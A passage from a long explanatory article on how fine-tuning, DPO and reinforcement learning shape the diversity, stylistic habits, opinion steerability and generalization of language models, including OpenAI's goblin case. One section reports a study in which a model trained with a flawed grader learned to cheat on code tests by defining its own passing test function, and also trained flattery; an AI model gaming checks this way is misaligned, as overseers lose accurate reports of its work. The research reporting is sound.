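| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | −64, −6, 0 | 30% | −39, +21, −37 | 45% | 95% |
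| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56, −6, −1 | 37% | −49, −9, −4 | 37% | 100% |
| Contested values (PRISM) | −75, −3, +1 | 22% | −65, −11, −1 | 22% | 95% |
| Average of all 15 tasks | −62, −4, +4 | 38% | −38, −23, −5 | 34% | 93% |

On average, the effective number of responses fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for both Think and Instruct. SFT caused most of the diversity loss in Think, while DPO removed much more diversity in Instruct than in Think.

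Later stages appear to remove less diversity in this table partly because they started with less. DPO removed 4 of Think's remaining 38 points, about a tenth, and 23 of Instruct's remaining 62, more than a third.

Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of its diversity. This second round of SFT reduced the loss to 38%, so it increased diversity. The study therefore doesn't show how much diversity the Instruct data would remove from a base model.

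Testing a single sequence of stages can't separate the effect of one stage from the effects of those before it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this problem in a study of models' values by comparing five training paths: SFT alone, and SFT followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. A similar comparison for diversity would show whether DPO removes little diversity because its effect is weak or because SFT came first.

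### Narrow data or a narrow format?

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's large loss of diversity at SFT to its two teacher models. SFT trains a model to match its examples, so if two similar models wrote all the examples, a model that matches them well will produce a narrow range of responses. The recovery of diversity in Instruct fits this explanation, since its examples came from more sources.

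*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) offers some independent support. It found that when models are fine-tuned on text from other language models, using diverse sources can preserve more of the original breadth. But the Think and Instruct data differ in more than the number of teachers. For example, only the Think data contained reasoning, and only the Instruct data contained examples of function calls. Karouzos and colleagues did not train models on datasets that differed only in the number of teachers.

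To test whether reasoning before answering caused the narrowing, the researchers suppressed it by starting each Think response with an empty reasoning section. For all the diversity figures, they removed any reasoning text and measured only the final answers. On GSM8K, embedding distance was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without. On PRISM, suppressing reasoning raised it only from 0.091 to 0.102. They conclude that suppressing reasoning does not recover diversity, and that training has built the narrowing into the weights.

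The paper's own scores for summaries contradict this conclusion as a general claim. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, embedding distance was 0.353 for the base model, 0.161 for Think and 0.323 for Think without reasoning. Suppressing reasoning restored more than four-fifths of the lost distance there, about two-thirds on CNN/DailyMail, a set of news articles, and about a fifth on XSum. Without reasoning, the summaries also got much worse. On CNN/DailyMail, an AI judge preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it.

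### What RL-Zero shows about reinforcement learning

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but this is not strong evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity. Most of them had not improved much over the base model, and a model that has barely changed will keep most of its diversity. On GSM8K, their first answers were right 50–61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

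One version, trained longer with code rewards, is an exception. Its success rate on the programming problems in HumanEval rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, while embedding distance went from 0.411 to 0.439. So reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without making its responses more alike overall. But most of the remaining variety was in failed programs, and the distance among correct ones was only 0.071.

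The 93% average also includes some large losses. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models lost 44–51% of the base model's embedding distance without any SFT. The effective number of responses fell only from 2.2 to about 2.0, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the measure.

The type of reward seems to matter too. Averaged over all tasks, the model trained on instruction-following rewards kept 99% of its diversity, compared with 88% for one trained on code rewards. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that pass/fail tests of code narrow the range of solutions more than instruction-following rewards do.

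### Fewer mistakes or fewer correct answers

Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers, which is why Karouzos and colleagues also measured embedding distance among the correct responses alone.

On GSM8K, the distance among all responses fell by 0.094 between the base model and the final Instruct model, from 0.172 to 0.078. Among correct responses it fell by 0.061, from 0.135 to 0.074. Dividing 0.061 by 0.094 gives 65%, the share of the loss that was narrowing among correct answers. The same calculation for all six tasks with checkable answers gives:

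| Task | All responses, base → Instruct | Correct responses, base → Instruct | Share that was narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| IFEval (format instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
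| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The figures from Karouzos and colleagues quoted earlier are a little lower for mathematics and IFEval. For MBPP they report 38%, but that is the share due to removing errors when calculated from these scores, so they may have swapped the two shares.

The low HumanEval figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A problem needs at least two correct answers before the distance between them can be measured, and the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems even once in 16 attempts. Its score could therefore draw on at most 23 problems, while the tuned models' scores cover nearly the whole test.

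Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct MBPP programs, ignoring differences in wording. The average structural distance fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think, which suggests that training removed variety among correct solutions as well as errors.

This loss of variety reduces the benefit of sampling several answers. Majority voting, for example, picks the most frequent of the sampled answers. With 16 samples on GSM8K, it raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4, but Think had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between models with equal accuracy. On MATH algebra, one of the RL-Zero models and Think without reasoning both got about 49% of first answers right. Majority voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as diverse, and 7 points for Think without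 reasoning. Variety among the wrong answers probably contributed too, because voting works best when mistakes are spread across many different answers.

### Limits of the Olmo 3 study

All 13 checkpoints come from one model family at one size. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. At 1.0, the base model's average embedding distance was 0.368 instead of 0.323, so the study may understate how much diversity users lose when they switch from a base model to a tuned one. The difference is small compared with the 62% loss at SFT, but it is larger than the average effect of reinforcement learning in either line. The researchers report no such check for the tuned models, which may respond differently to temperature.

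### Other models

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Chenghao Yang, 2026) measured token-level diversity using the "branching factor", the exponential of the average entropy per token, which represents the effective number of plausible next tokens. On a story-writing task, the stage with the largest effect differed between two sizes of OLMo-2. In the 7-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion version, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

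Yang also examined a public set of checkpoints that includes a model trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. SFT cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Applied separately to the SFT model, DPO reduced it to 2.17 and PPO to 2.19. SFT therefore accounted for about 90% of the total drop with either method.

A variant that repeats DPO on fresh responses avoided part of the further loss of diversity. Yang suggests that collecting new preferences on the model's latest output exposes it to responses that a fixed dataset misses. This explanation is incomplete, because PPO also learns from fresh responses. The DPO variant also updates its reference model, which may matter more.

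Another of Yang's experiments suggests how SFT could narrow a model so quickly. A base model, Llama-3-70B, wrote most of each response, but whenever it was unsure of the next word, a small tuned model supplied one. The tuned model supplied most of its words near the beginning, and the branching factor then dropped. Yang hypothesizes that the base model already contains narrow, assistant-like ways of continuing, and that tuning mainly teaches it to start with words such as "Sure" that lead into them.

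Reinforcement learning does reduce diversity in some models. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured how surprising each new response is to a language model that has already seen the earlier ones. On two sets of prompts, the diversity of OLMo-2-7B fell by a statistically significant amount at each stage of training (SFT, DPO and RLVR). The small gain that Think made from reinforcement learning therefore doesn't generalize to all models, and may have depended on how little diversity Think had left.

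Results for pass@k on reasoning tasks conflict too. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) found that pass@k falls rapidly during SFT even as single-attempt accuracy improves, and that later reinforcement learning does not restore it. But in the controlled experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B described earlier, the copy trained with SFT stayed ahead of the base model at every k, while the copies trained with GRPO fell behind.

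Earlier studies also disagreed about which stage is responsible. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper by O'Mahony and colleagues, followed a series of models through each step of a controlled tuning process. It distinguished the diversity of next-token predictions from the diversity of complete outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based tuning affected the two differently. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the paper attributed narrowing in creative tasks to the reward step, while other researchers attributed narrowing in stories to DPO. Kirk and colleagues had earlier found that RLHF reduced diversity in summaries but made no meaningful difference for general instructions.

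### Models can also be too varied

All these comparisons use the base model as the standard, but its level of variety is not necessarily the right one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* instead compares a model with the people it is meant to imitate. It measures collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match, and divides the model's value by the human value to get a ratio, R. An R of 1 means the model is as varied as people, a higher R means it is too uniform, and a lower R means it is too varied.

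Suppose people split 50/30/20 among three answers to a survey question. Two randomly chosen people agree with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If a model splits 80/15/5, two of its answers match with probability 0.665, so R is 0.665 / 0.38 = 1.75.

SFT on a small dataset can make a model's answers too similar even when its errors have no consistent direction. Suppose the true split between two answers is 50/50, and half of all small datasets lead to a 70/30 model while the other half lead to a 30/70 model. These models are right on average, but each has a collision probability (the chance that two sampled answers match) of 0.58 instead of 0.50. Consistent errors can instead make answers too varied, such as when a model spreads its probability too evenly because it hasn't yet learned which answers are common.

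With more data, both kinds of error should shrink. The paper proves that

|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

where C is the collision probability. SFT on human answers works to reduce this KL divergence. If training brings it close to zero, the model's diversity must approach the human level.

The researchers tested this on four small instruction-tuned models, two from the Gemma family and two from Qwen. They gave each model a survey question and a description of a demographic group, then compared its answers with those of real respondents. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models were too uniform on all three surveys, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could make answers more uniform. The ratio for the Qwen model that started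 closest to the human level of 1 rose to 2.22 on one survey, then fell again with more data.

Before fine-tuning, both Qwen models wrote programs that were more varied in structure than the accepted human solutions to the same programming problems, while both Gemma models' programs were less varied. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models closer to the human level.

Even when the median ratio is 1, individual questions can be far off, and a model can have the right amount of disagreement while favouring the wrong answers. But the results show that SFT has no built-in tendency to reduce diversity. It moves a model toward the level of variety in its training examples. That level was higher than the model's starting level for survey answers from thousands of people, and much lower for worked solutions from two reasoning models.

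### Whether reinforcement learning is to blame

Training stages other than reinforcement learning also narrow language models, sometimes more than reinforcement learning does. Text-davinci-002 became repetitive without RLHF. In Olmo 3's Think line, almost all the loss of diversity came before any reinforcement learning, and in Yang's RLHF checkpoints, most of it came before PPO.

Reinforcement learning can still be the main cause in a particular case. On GSM8K, Instruct lost 39% of the base model's diversity at SFT, regained 21 points at DPO and then lost 37 points during reinforcement learning. That last drop may have happened because learning from sampled answers makes common answers more likely, so they are sampled and reinforced even more often.

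Attributing diversity loss to individual stages can also hide where it began. One of Think's two teachers, DeepSeek-R1, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. If that training narrowed its answers, SFT would have passed the narrowness on to Olmo 3, and the study would count the loss under SFT. Text-davinci-002 may have inherited narrowness in a similar way, since its highly rated samples may have come partly from RLHF models. Selecting samples by rating also favours the same responses a reward model would, even without reinforcement learning. Researchers could measure this inherited narrowing by fine-tuning one copy of a base model on a teacher's answers from before its reinforcement learning, and another copy on its answers to the same prompts afterwards.

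A model trained with much more reinforcement learning than Think could lose a larger share of its diversity at that stage. Think's reinforcement learning stage used about 105,000 prompts, while its SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples. Outsiders can't measure how much diversity a model lost at each stage unless the developer releases a checkpoint from every stage.

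## How a rewarded style or opinion spreads to other prompts

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case in a deployed product of a trained style appearing where nobody rewarded it. The company's models had begun to fill their answers with metaphors about goblins and gremlins. OpenAI inspected its rewards and training data and traced the metaphors to a reward meant for just one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

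### The goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company looked into the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. It found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common, but nobody was especially alarmed.

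GPT-5.4 brought a much bigger rise, and most mentions of "goblin" came from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose a personality, which added a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). The Nerdy prompt described a playful, wise mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

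A playful prompt could account for some goblins, but not for their growth from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For the same task, some answers contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and others did not. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, tended to give the answers with creature words higher scores. It did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. (Audits of public reward models have found similar preferences for surface features.)

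OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the two words rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The same proportional rise can mean very different absolute increases. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 5%, the share of other answers mentioning them might have risen from 0.02% to 0.1%.

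A language model computes a score for every possible next token, and each token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Training could spread a rare word to other prompts by adding the same amount to its score in every context, which would multiply its probability by about the same factor each time. OpenAI's post doesn't examine whether the model changed in this way.

To explain why the habit kept growing, OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

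1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it samples.
4. Developers reuse sampled answers as examples for SFT.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

Because of the fourth step, a model can keep a habit after training stops rewarding it. SFT raises the probability of every token in an example, including tokens that had nothing to do with why developers chose the example.

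OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often once Nerdy was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Goblins were more common in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option.

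As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction that Codex should never mention such creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026).

### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI found by direct measurement that mentions of goblins were concentrated in Nerdy responses, that answers with creature words scored higher, that use of these words rose in parallel in responses without the Nerdy prompt, and that the words appeared in GPT-5.5's SFT data. The causal links between these findings are inferences, some better supported than others.

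The evidence that the reward caused the habit is fairly strong, because the comparison held the task fixed. But answers that mention goblins are probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the same answer again would isolate the word's effect on the score, but the post doesn't describe such a test.

OpenAI says the evidence "suggests" that the effect of Nerdy training transferred to other prompts. That evidence is the parallel rise in creature words under both conditions, which another reward or an earlier batch of examples could also have caused. A training run without the Nerdy reward would settle the question, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

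The SFT loop has the least evidence behind it. Goblins in the data show that the loop could operate, but not how much it contributed. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data as part of the same response, so even if a successor model didn't mention goblins, we couldn't tell which change had mattered.

PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* compares goblin mentions in ordinary use of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional. The habit therefore spread mostly to personalities with a similar tone. This doesn't contradict the near-equal growth during training, since that comparison follows a model through training and this one compares two released products. The declines suggest that a system prompt asking for a businesslike tone was enough to suppress the habit.

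Some evidence comes from outside the company. The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena, a site that collects people's votes on chatbots, as saying that the trend also appeared in its traffic, where no instruction suppressed the words. The poster then tried to get GPT-5.5 to mention goblins and mostly failed. The model answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and ten conversations about fantasy and adventure produced no goblins either.

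The author took this as evidence against the idea that goblins came from human-feedback training. OpenAI's account suggests otherwise, and the test was too small to rule much out. If a word appears in 1% of responses, a sample of ten will not include it about 90% of the time. The prompts may also have been the wrong kind, because the model's habit was to use goblins in metaphors. A model that compares a software bug to a goblin won't necessarily mention goblins when someone asks about fantasy.

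### Why some habits stay with their prompt

A controlled experiment with the same word helps to explain when a habit spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on answers that always included "goblin", with one system prompt per run, then tested each model under other system prompts. They used SFT rather than a reward, so the experiment reproduces the habit seen in OpenAI's models but not the way it arose.

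How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. When Llama-3.1-8B learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others, a gap of 9.6 percentage points. When a model learned the habit under a prompt called Playful Mentor, the gap was 61.9 points, so the habit appeared mostly under the training prompt.

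Zhao and colleagues explain this with a shared "default persona", the character a model adopts when it has no special instructions. If the training prompt evokes a character close to the default, training changes the default itself, and the model's responses to every other prompt change too. Training on a prompt that evokes a distinct character can change that character and leave the default alone.

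Researchers recorded each model's internal activity under 15 system prompts and measured how far it was from the activity with no system prompt. They then trained 120 models, using two base models and four behaviours (talking about goblins, flattery, cheating on code tests and terse reasoning). The further the activity under a training prompt was from the activity with no system prompt, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

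On this account, the spread of OpenAI's goblins is a little surprising, since mentions of them should have stayed mostly under a prompt as distinctive as Nerdy. The order of training may explain it. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then taught it the same habit under a particular persona. The gap in goblin mentions between the training prompt and the others averaged 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the first stage.

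Some of that is unsurprising, because the first stage had already put goblins everywhere. But goblin training also made a different behaviour, flattery, spread more widely. When the second stage taught flattery, the gap fell from 20.7 points to 7.4.

OpenAI's loop could work this way. If answers full of goblin references enter the general SFT data, the default persona learns to mention goblins too, and later training under a special prompt may then strengthen the habit under all prompts. This is a conjecture, since OpenAI's post doesn't say which system prompts accompanied the examples.

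Behaviour learned from a reward can spread just as widely. Zhao and colleagues used GRPO and a system prompt for a programmer to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader, which a program could pass by defining its own test function that checked nothing. The original model never cheated in this way. After training, it cheated on 49.8% of problems under that prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade it.

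Zhao and colleagues also limited the spread by penalizing changes in how the model responds with no system prompt, while leaving it free to change under the training prompt. In the goblin experiment with Llama, this kept the rate at 64.0% under the training prompt and cut it to 6.1% under the others. In the programming experiment, cheating fell to 0.2% or less under every prompt, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. An ordinary KL penalty also eliminated the cheating, but left accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's.

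### Training a model toward one side of a disagreement

Opinions can spread in the same way as verbal tics, and a slant is harder to notice than a tic. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) is one of several studies of the opinions language models express and how far prompts can change them. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks. Comparisons of released models can't show which part of training is responsible, because a base model and a finished assistant differ in so many ways.

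Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, isolated one cause by training models toward one side of a disagreement and changing nothing else. They distinguish two effects:

- **Default collapse:** with a neutral prompt, the model's responses concentrate on one perspective.
- **Steerability loss:** explicit instructions to take another perspective become less effective.

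A model can have the first problem without the second. An assistant that suggests a meat recipe by default is still useful to vegans as long as it changes the recipe when they mention their diet.

The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas built around six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, a choice that reflects a person's comfort with uncertainty. Each question has two reasonable answers, one for each side of its dimension. Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model toward each side of each dimension, for 12 runs in total, using about 220 to 250 training questions per dimension. They held out every question about work and family to test whether the effects would spread to new subjects.

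The table gives Llama-3.1's averages on questions it had not seen. The last column shows the effect of a repair described below.

| Measure | Before | After one-sided SFT | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side, neutral prompt | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Written answers, neutral prompt (4 = balanced, 7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
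| Written answers, told which side to take (7 = requested side) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The balanced starting point is a product of the design, because every question counts once with each side as the target.

The effects reached well beyond the training questions. On work and family, subjects absent from training, the models chose the trained side 99% of the time and followed instructions to take either side on only 1% of questions. They also leaned toward the trained side in free-form answers, though they had trained only on multiple choice. After 48 updates of one question each, steerability had already fallen from 88% to 27%.

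The final models kept some of their steerability in written answers but lost nearly all of it on multiple-choice questions. When told to argue for the side opposite to their training, they scored 5.12 on average, down from 6.28 but still on the requested side of neutral. When given two options and the same kind of instruction, they picked the trained side's option almost every time.

### Weaker penalties and disagreeing annotators

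Dierking and colleagues repeated the training with RLHF on Llama-3.1 and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so the values below are converted. With RLHF, the models chose the trained side on 52% of questions at β = 0.2, 69% at 0.05 and 90% at 0.02.

Those percentages are imperfect evidence because they compare the probabilities of the letters A and B, and the RLHF models often gave the two letters together less than half of the total probability. The written answers show the same trend, though, rising from 4.42 at β = 0.2 to 6.16 at β = 0.001.

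The penalty's effect on steerability differed between the two formats. A weaker penalty made models harder to steer in multiple choice, but in written answers the models with the weakest penalty ended up easier to steer than several with stronger penalties, scoring 5.38 at β = 0.001 compared with 4.31 at β = 0.1. Longer training reduced steerability at every β in both formats, so the evidence for the effect of training length is stronger than the evidence for the effect of the penalty.

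The DPO runs are the clearest evidence that a model's default can collapse while the model remains steerable. The default collapsed almost completely at every β, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. At least in this setting, a developer can therefore give a model a firm default that instructions can still override.

In some RLHF runs, the researchers reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of training questions to imitate disagreement among annotators. At the weakest penalty, models trained on a 75/25 split gave the trained side 93% of the time, about the same as models trained on unanimous labels (92%). The formula for the RLHF optimum predicts this sharpening. Models trained on a 55/45 split gave the trained side 70% of the time. The reward models for that split had learned only tiny differences between the answers and often failed to identify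 the majority's side.

Dierking and colleagues say their setup is not meant to describe deployed models, whose training combines many objectives and values. They ran each configuration only once. The experiments show what one-sided training pressure can do, but not how much of it commercial assistants receive.

### Failing to recognize a view or declining to give it

When a model ignores an instruction to take the collectivist side, it may not recognize which answer is collectivist, or it may recognize the answer and still not give it. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues described one side of a dimension and asked the model which of two answers matched the description. The prompt made clear that the question was not about the model's own preference. They counted a question as recognized only if the model matched both sides correctly.

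Recognition fell from 76% to 11% along with steerability. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognize the right answer. On a smaller set, it recognized the right answer but didn't choose it when told to. The researchers conclude that steering fails mainly because the model doesn't recognize the right answer, and only in small part because it refuses to choose it.

However, a model with intact knowledge could also fail this test. Random guessing would match both sides on 25% of questions, so a score of 11% means the models often gave the same answer whichever side the prompt described. A strong habit of picking the trained answer would produce this pattern. The written answers also fit this explanation, since models that had forgotten what collectivism meant would have struggled to argue for it.

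The repair also suggests that the models still had the knowledge. The researchers trained the collapsed models only on recognition questions. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models kept their trained default on 90% of questions. The default weakened in two of the 12 runs, to 74% and 35%. Dierking and colleagues point out that some of the recovery may have come from the very similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts. In one run, most of the written answers after the repair were malformed.

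Results on a second dataset weaken the proposed link between recognition and steering. Using survey questions from the Pew Research Center, the researchers trained models toward the majority view of very liberal Democrats or of very conservative Republicans. Before training, the model already gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the political questions, and it followed instructions to take either group's side on only 46%. One-sided training lowered this steerability to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. If steering failed because recognition failed, recognition should have fallen too. Training on recognition questions still raised steerability to 66%, above the original 46%.

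### Setting the mix of views in advance

The repair restored a model's ability to take other views on request, but left its default one-sided. For questions on which a developer wants several views to appear without prompting, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses a target q, which gives the share of responses that should express each view. Training then maximizes the usual RLHF objective subject to the constraint

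KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ε

where p is the model's actual mix of views and ε is the permitted deviation. In practice, the constraint becomes an extra penalty with its own weight, λ:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · KL(p ‖ q)

At the optimum, the share of each view s is a compromise between its share under ordinary RLHF and its target:

p\*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−w) · q(s)^w, with w = λ / (β + λ)

If annotators prefer one view to another 60/40 and the reference model gives both equal probability, ordinary RLHF at β = 0.1 produces a 98/2 split. With a target of 50/50, the optimum is 88/12 at λ = 0.1 and 59/41 at λ = 1. With this target, lowering β further no longer eliminates the minority view. At λ = 1, the majority view's share stays below 60% however small β becomes.

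Among responses that express the same view, the relative proportions are the same as under ordinary RLHF. The method therefore controls how often each view appears, but doesn't prevent all defences of a view from sounding alike.

Dierking and colleagues tested the method in two runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each run rewarded one side of one dimension and set a target distribution for answers on a second. An AI judge placed each written answer on a seven-point scale between the two sides of the second dimension. In the first run, the reward favoured competition and material success, and the model's probability of choosing that side rose from 43% to 97%. Its answers about authority also moved closer to their target distribution, which had most of its weight near the two extremes, as measured by a fall in KL divergence from 0.58 to 0.24.

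The second run rewarded indulgence over restraint and targeted an even split between individualism and collectivism. The divergence fell only from 1.12 to 0.67, and most of that drop came from fewer neutral answers. Many of the questions involved both dimensions, so the reward conflicted with the target.

The version they trained is also looser than the one in the formula. Estimating the mix of views for each prompt would take many samples, so the method pools answers from all the relevant prompts and compares the overall mix with the target. A model could match the target by always giving the individualist answer to one question and the collectivist answer to another. Dierking and colleagues argue that the overall mix is what matters in deployment, but someone who asks only one of those questions would get the same side every time.

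## How well trained behaviour carries over to unfamiliar prompts

Developers tune a model on a limited set of prompts, but users ask it about many other things. In the goblin case, a habit spread to prompts where nobody wanted it. Developers more often worry about the opposite, that a model will be honest, careful or good at summarizing only on prompts like the ones it trained on.

### Reddit posts, news articles and multi-step instructions

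Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT with RLHF on prompts that differed from the training data by varying amounts. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarize Reddit posts. They used about 120,000 posts with summaries for SFT, about 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model, and a β of 0.05 for RLHF. They then had the tuned models summarize news articles.

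The experiment on general instructions tested existing models from the AlpacaFarm project on two new sets of prompts. AlpacaEval collects prompts from several public datasets. Sequential Instructions, the harder of the two, has several steps in each prompt, and later steps often depend on earlier ones.

GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, and a model's score was the share of comparisons it won. Kirk and colleagues also calculated a generalization gap, which is the score on familiar prompts minus the score on unfamiliar ones. A model with a smaller gap isn't always better. For example, a model that scores 40% on familiar prompts and 30% on unfamiliar ones has a smaller gap than a model that scores 60% and 45%, but it does worse on both kinds of prompt.

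RLHF beat SFT on every set of prompts, familiar or not. The gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar prompts was about the same for both methods on news articles and AlpacaEval, and was clearly smaller for RLHF only on Sequential Instructions. When GPT-4 compared the two models' answers directly, RLHF's win rate over SFT was about 3.5 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar prompts. So there is good evidence that RLHF does better on unfamiliar prompts, but the evidence that its advantage grows as prompts become less familiar comes mostly from one test set.

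The reward model still performed well when the subject changed. Its choices matched human choices on 75.8% of Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of news comparisons. Best-of-n sampling from the SFT model, with 16 answers per prompt, had the same generalization gap as SFT alone. This suggests that the quality of news summaries fell because the SFT model wrote worse ones, not because the reward model chose badly.

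RLHF produced better summaries, but they were also more alike. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, and RLHF's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than SFT's, although a contradiction score showed no real difference. RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model did not, so the reward model's preferences can't fully explain the similarity across posts.

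Raising β lowered both quality and variety within a prompt, although according to the formula for the RLHF optimum it should have restored some of the SFT model's variety. This result is a reason not to use the formula to choose β.

### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Tuning can also damage skills a model already had. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained language models and robot-control models on new tasks and tested how much of their earlier knowledge and abilities they had lost. When SFT and reinforcement learning reached similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved significantly more. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the tuned model had moved from the base model, measured by the KL divergence between them on the new task.

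Their explanation is that a new task usually has many solutions, and reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find one close to the base model, while SFT can end up arbitrarily far from it.

In the earlier maths example, the model used a common method 30% of the time and an unusual one 2% of the time. It could learn to be right every time in several ways, which take it different distances from the base model:

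| Tuned model's answers | Reverse KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|
| Both methods, in their original 15 to 1 ratio | ln(1/0.32) ≈ 1.14 |
| Only the common method | ln(1/0.30) ≈ 1.20 |
| Only the unusual method | ln(1/0.02) ≈ 3.91 |
| Only a solution that the base model gives once in a million attempts | ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 |

The first row shows the smallest divergence possible for a model that never makes a mistake. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives, so it will usually end near the top of the table. SFT trains the model to copy examples, so if their author always used the unusual method, the model has to move to the third row.

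But the first two rows are almost equally close to the base model. Reinforcement learning could therefore keep a model close to its base and preserve its other skills while still eliminating the unusual method. So Shenfeld and colleagues can be right about forgetting even though GRPO lowered pass@k at large k in several experiments.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, argues that on new problems, SFT often limits a model to the kinds of reasoning in its examples, while reinforcement learning helps with tasks that need familiar steps in unfamiliar combinations. This would fit RLHF's advantage on Sequential Instructions, whose prompts combine what may be ordinary steps in new ways.

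### Training on dilemmas that resemble the test

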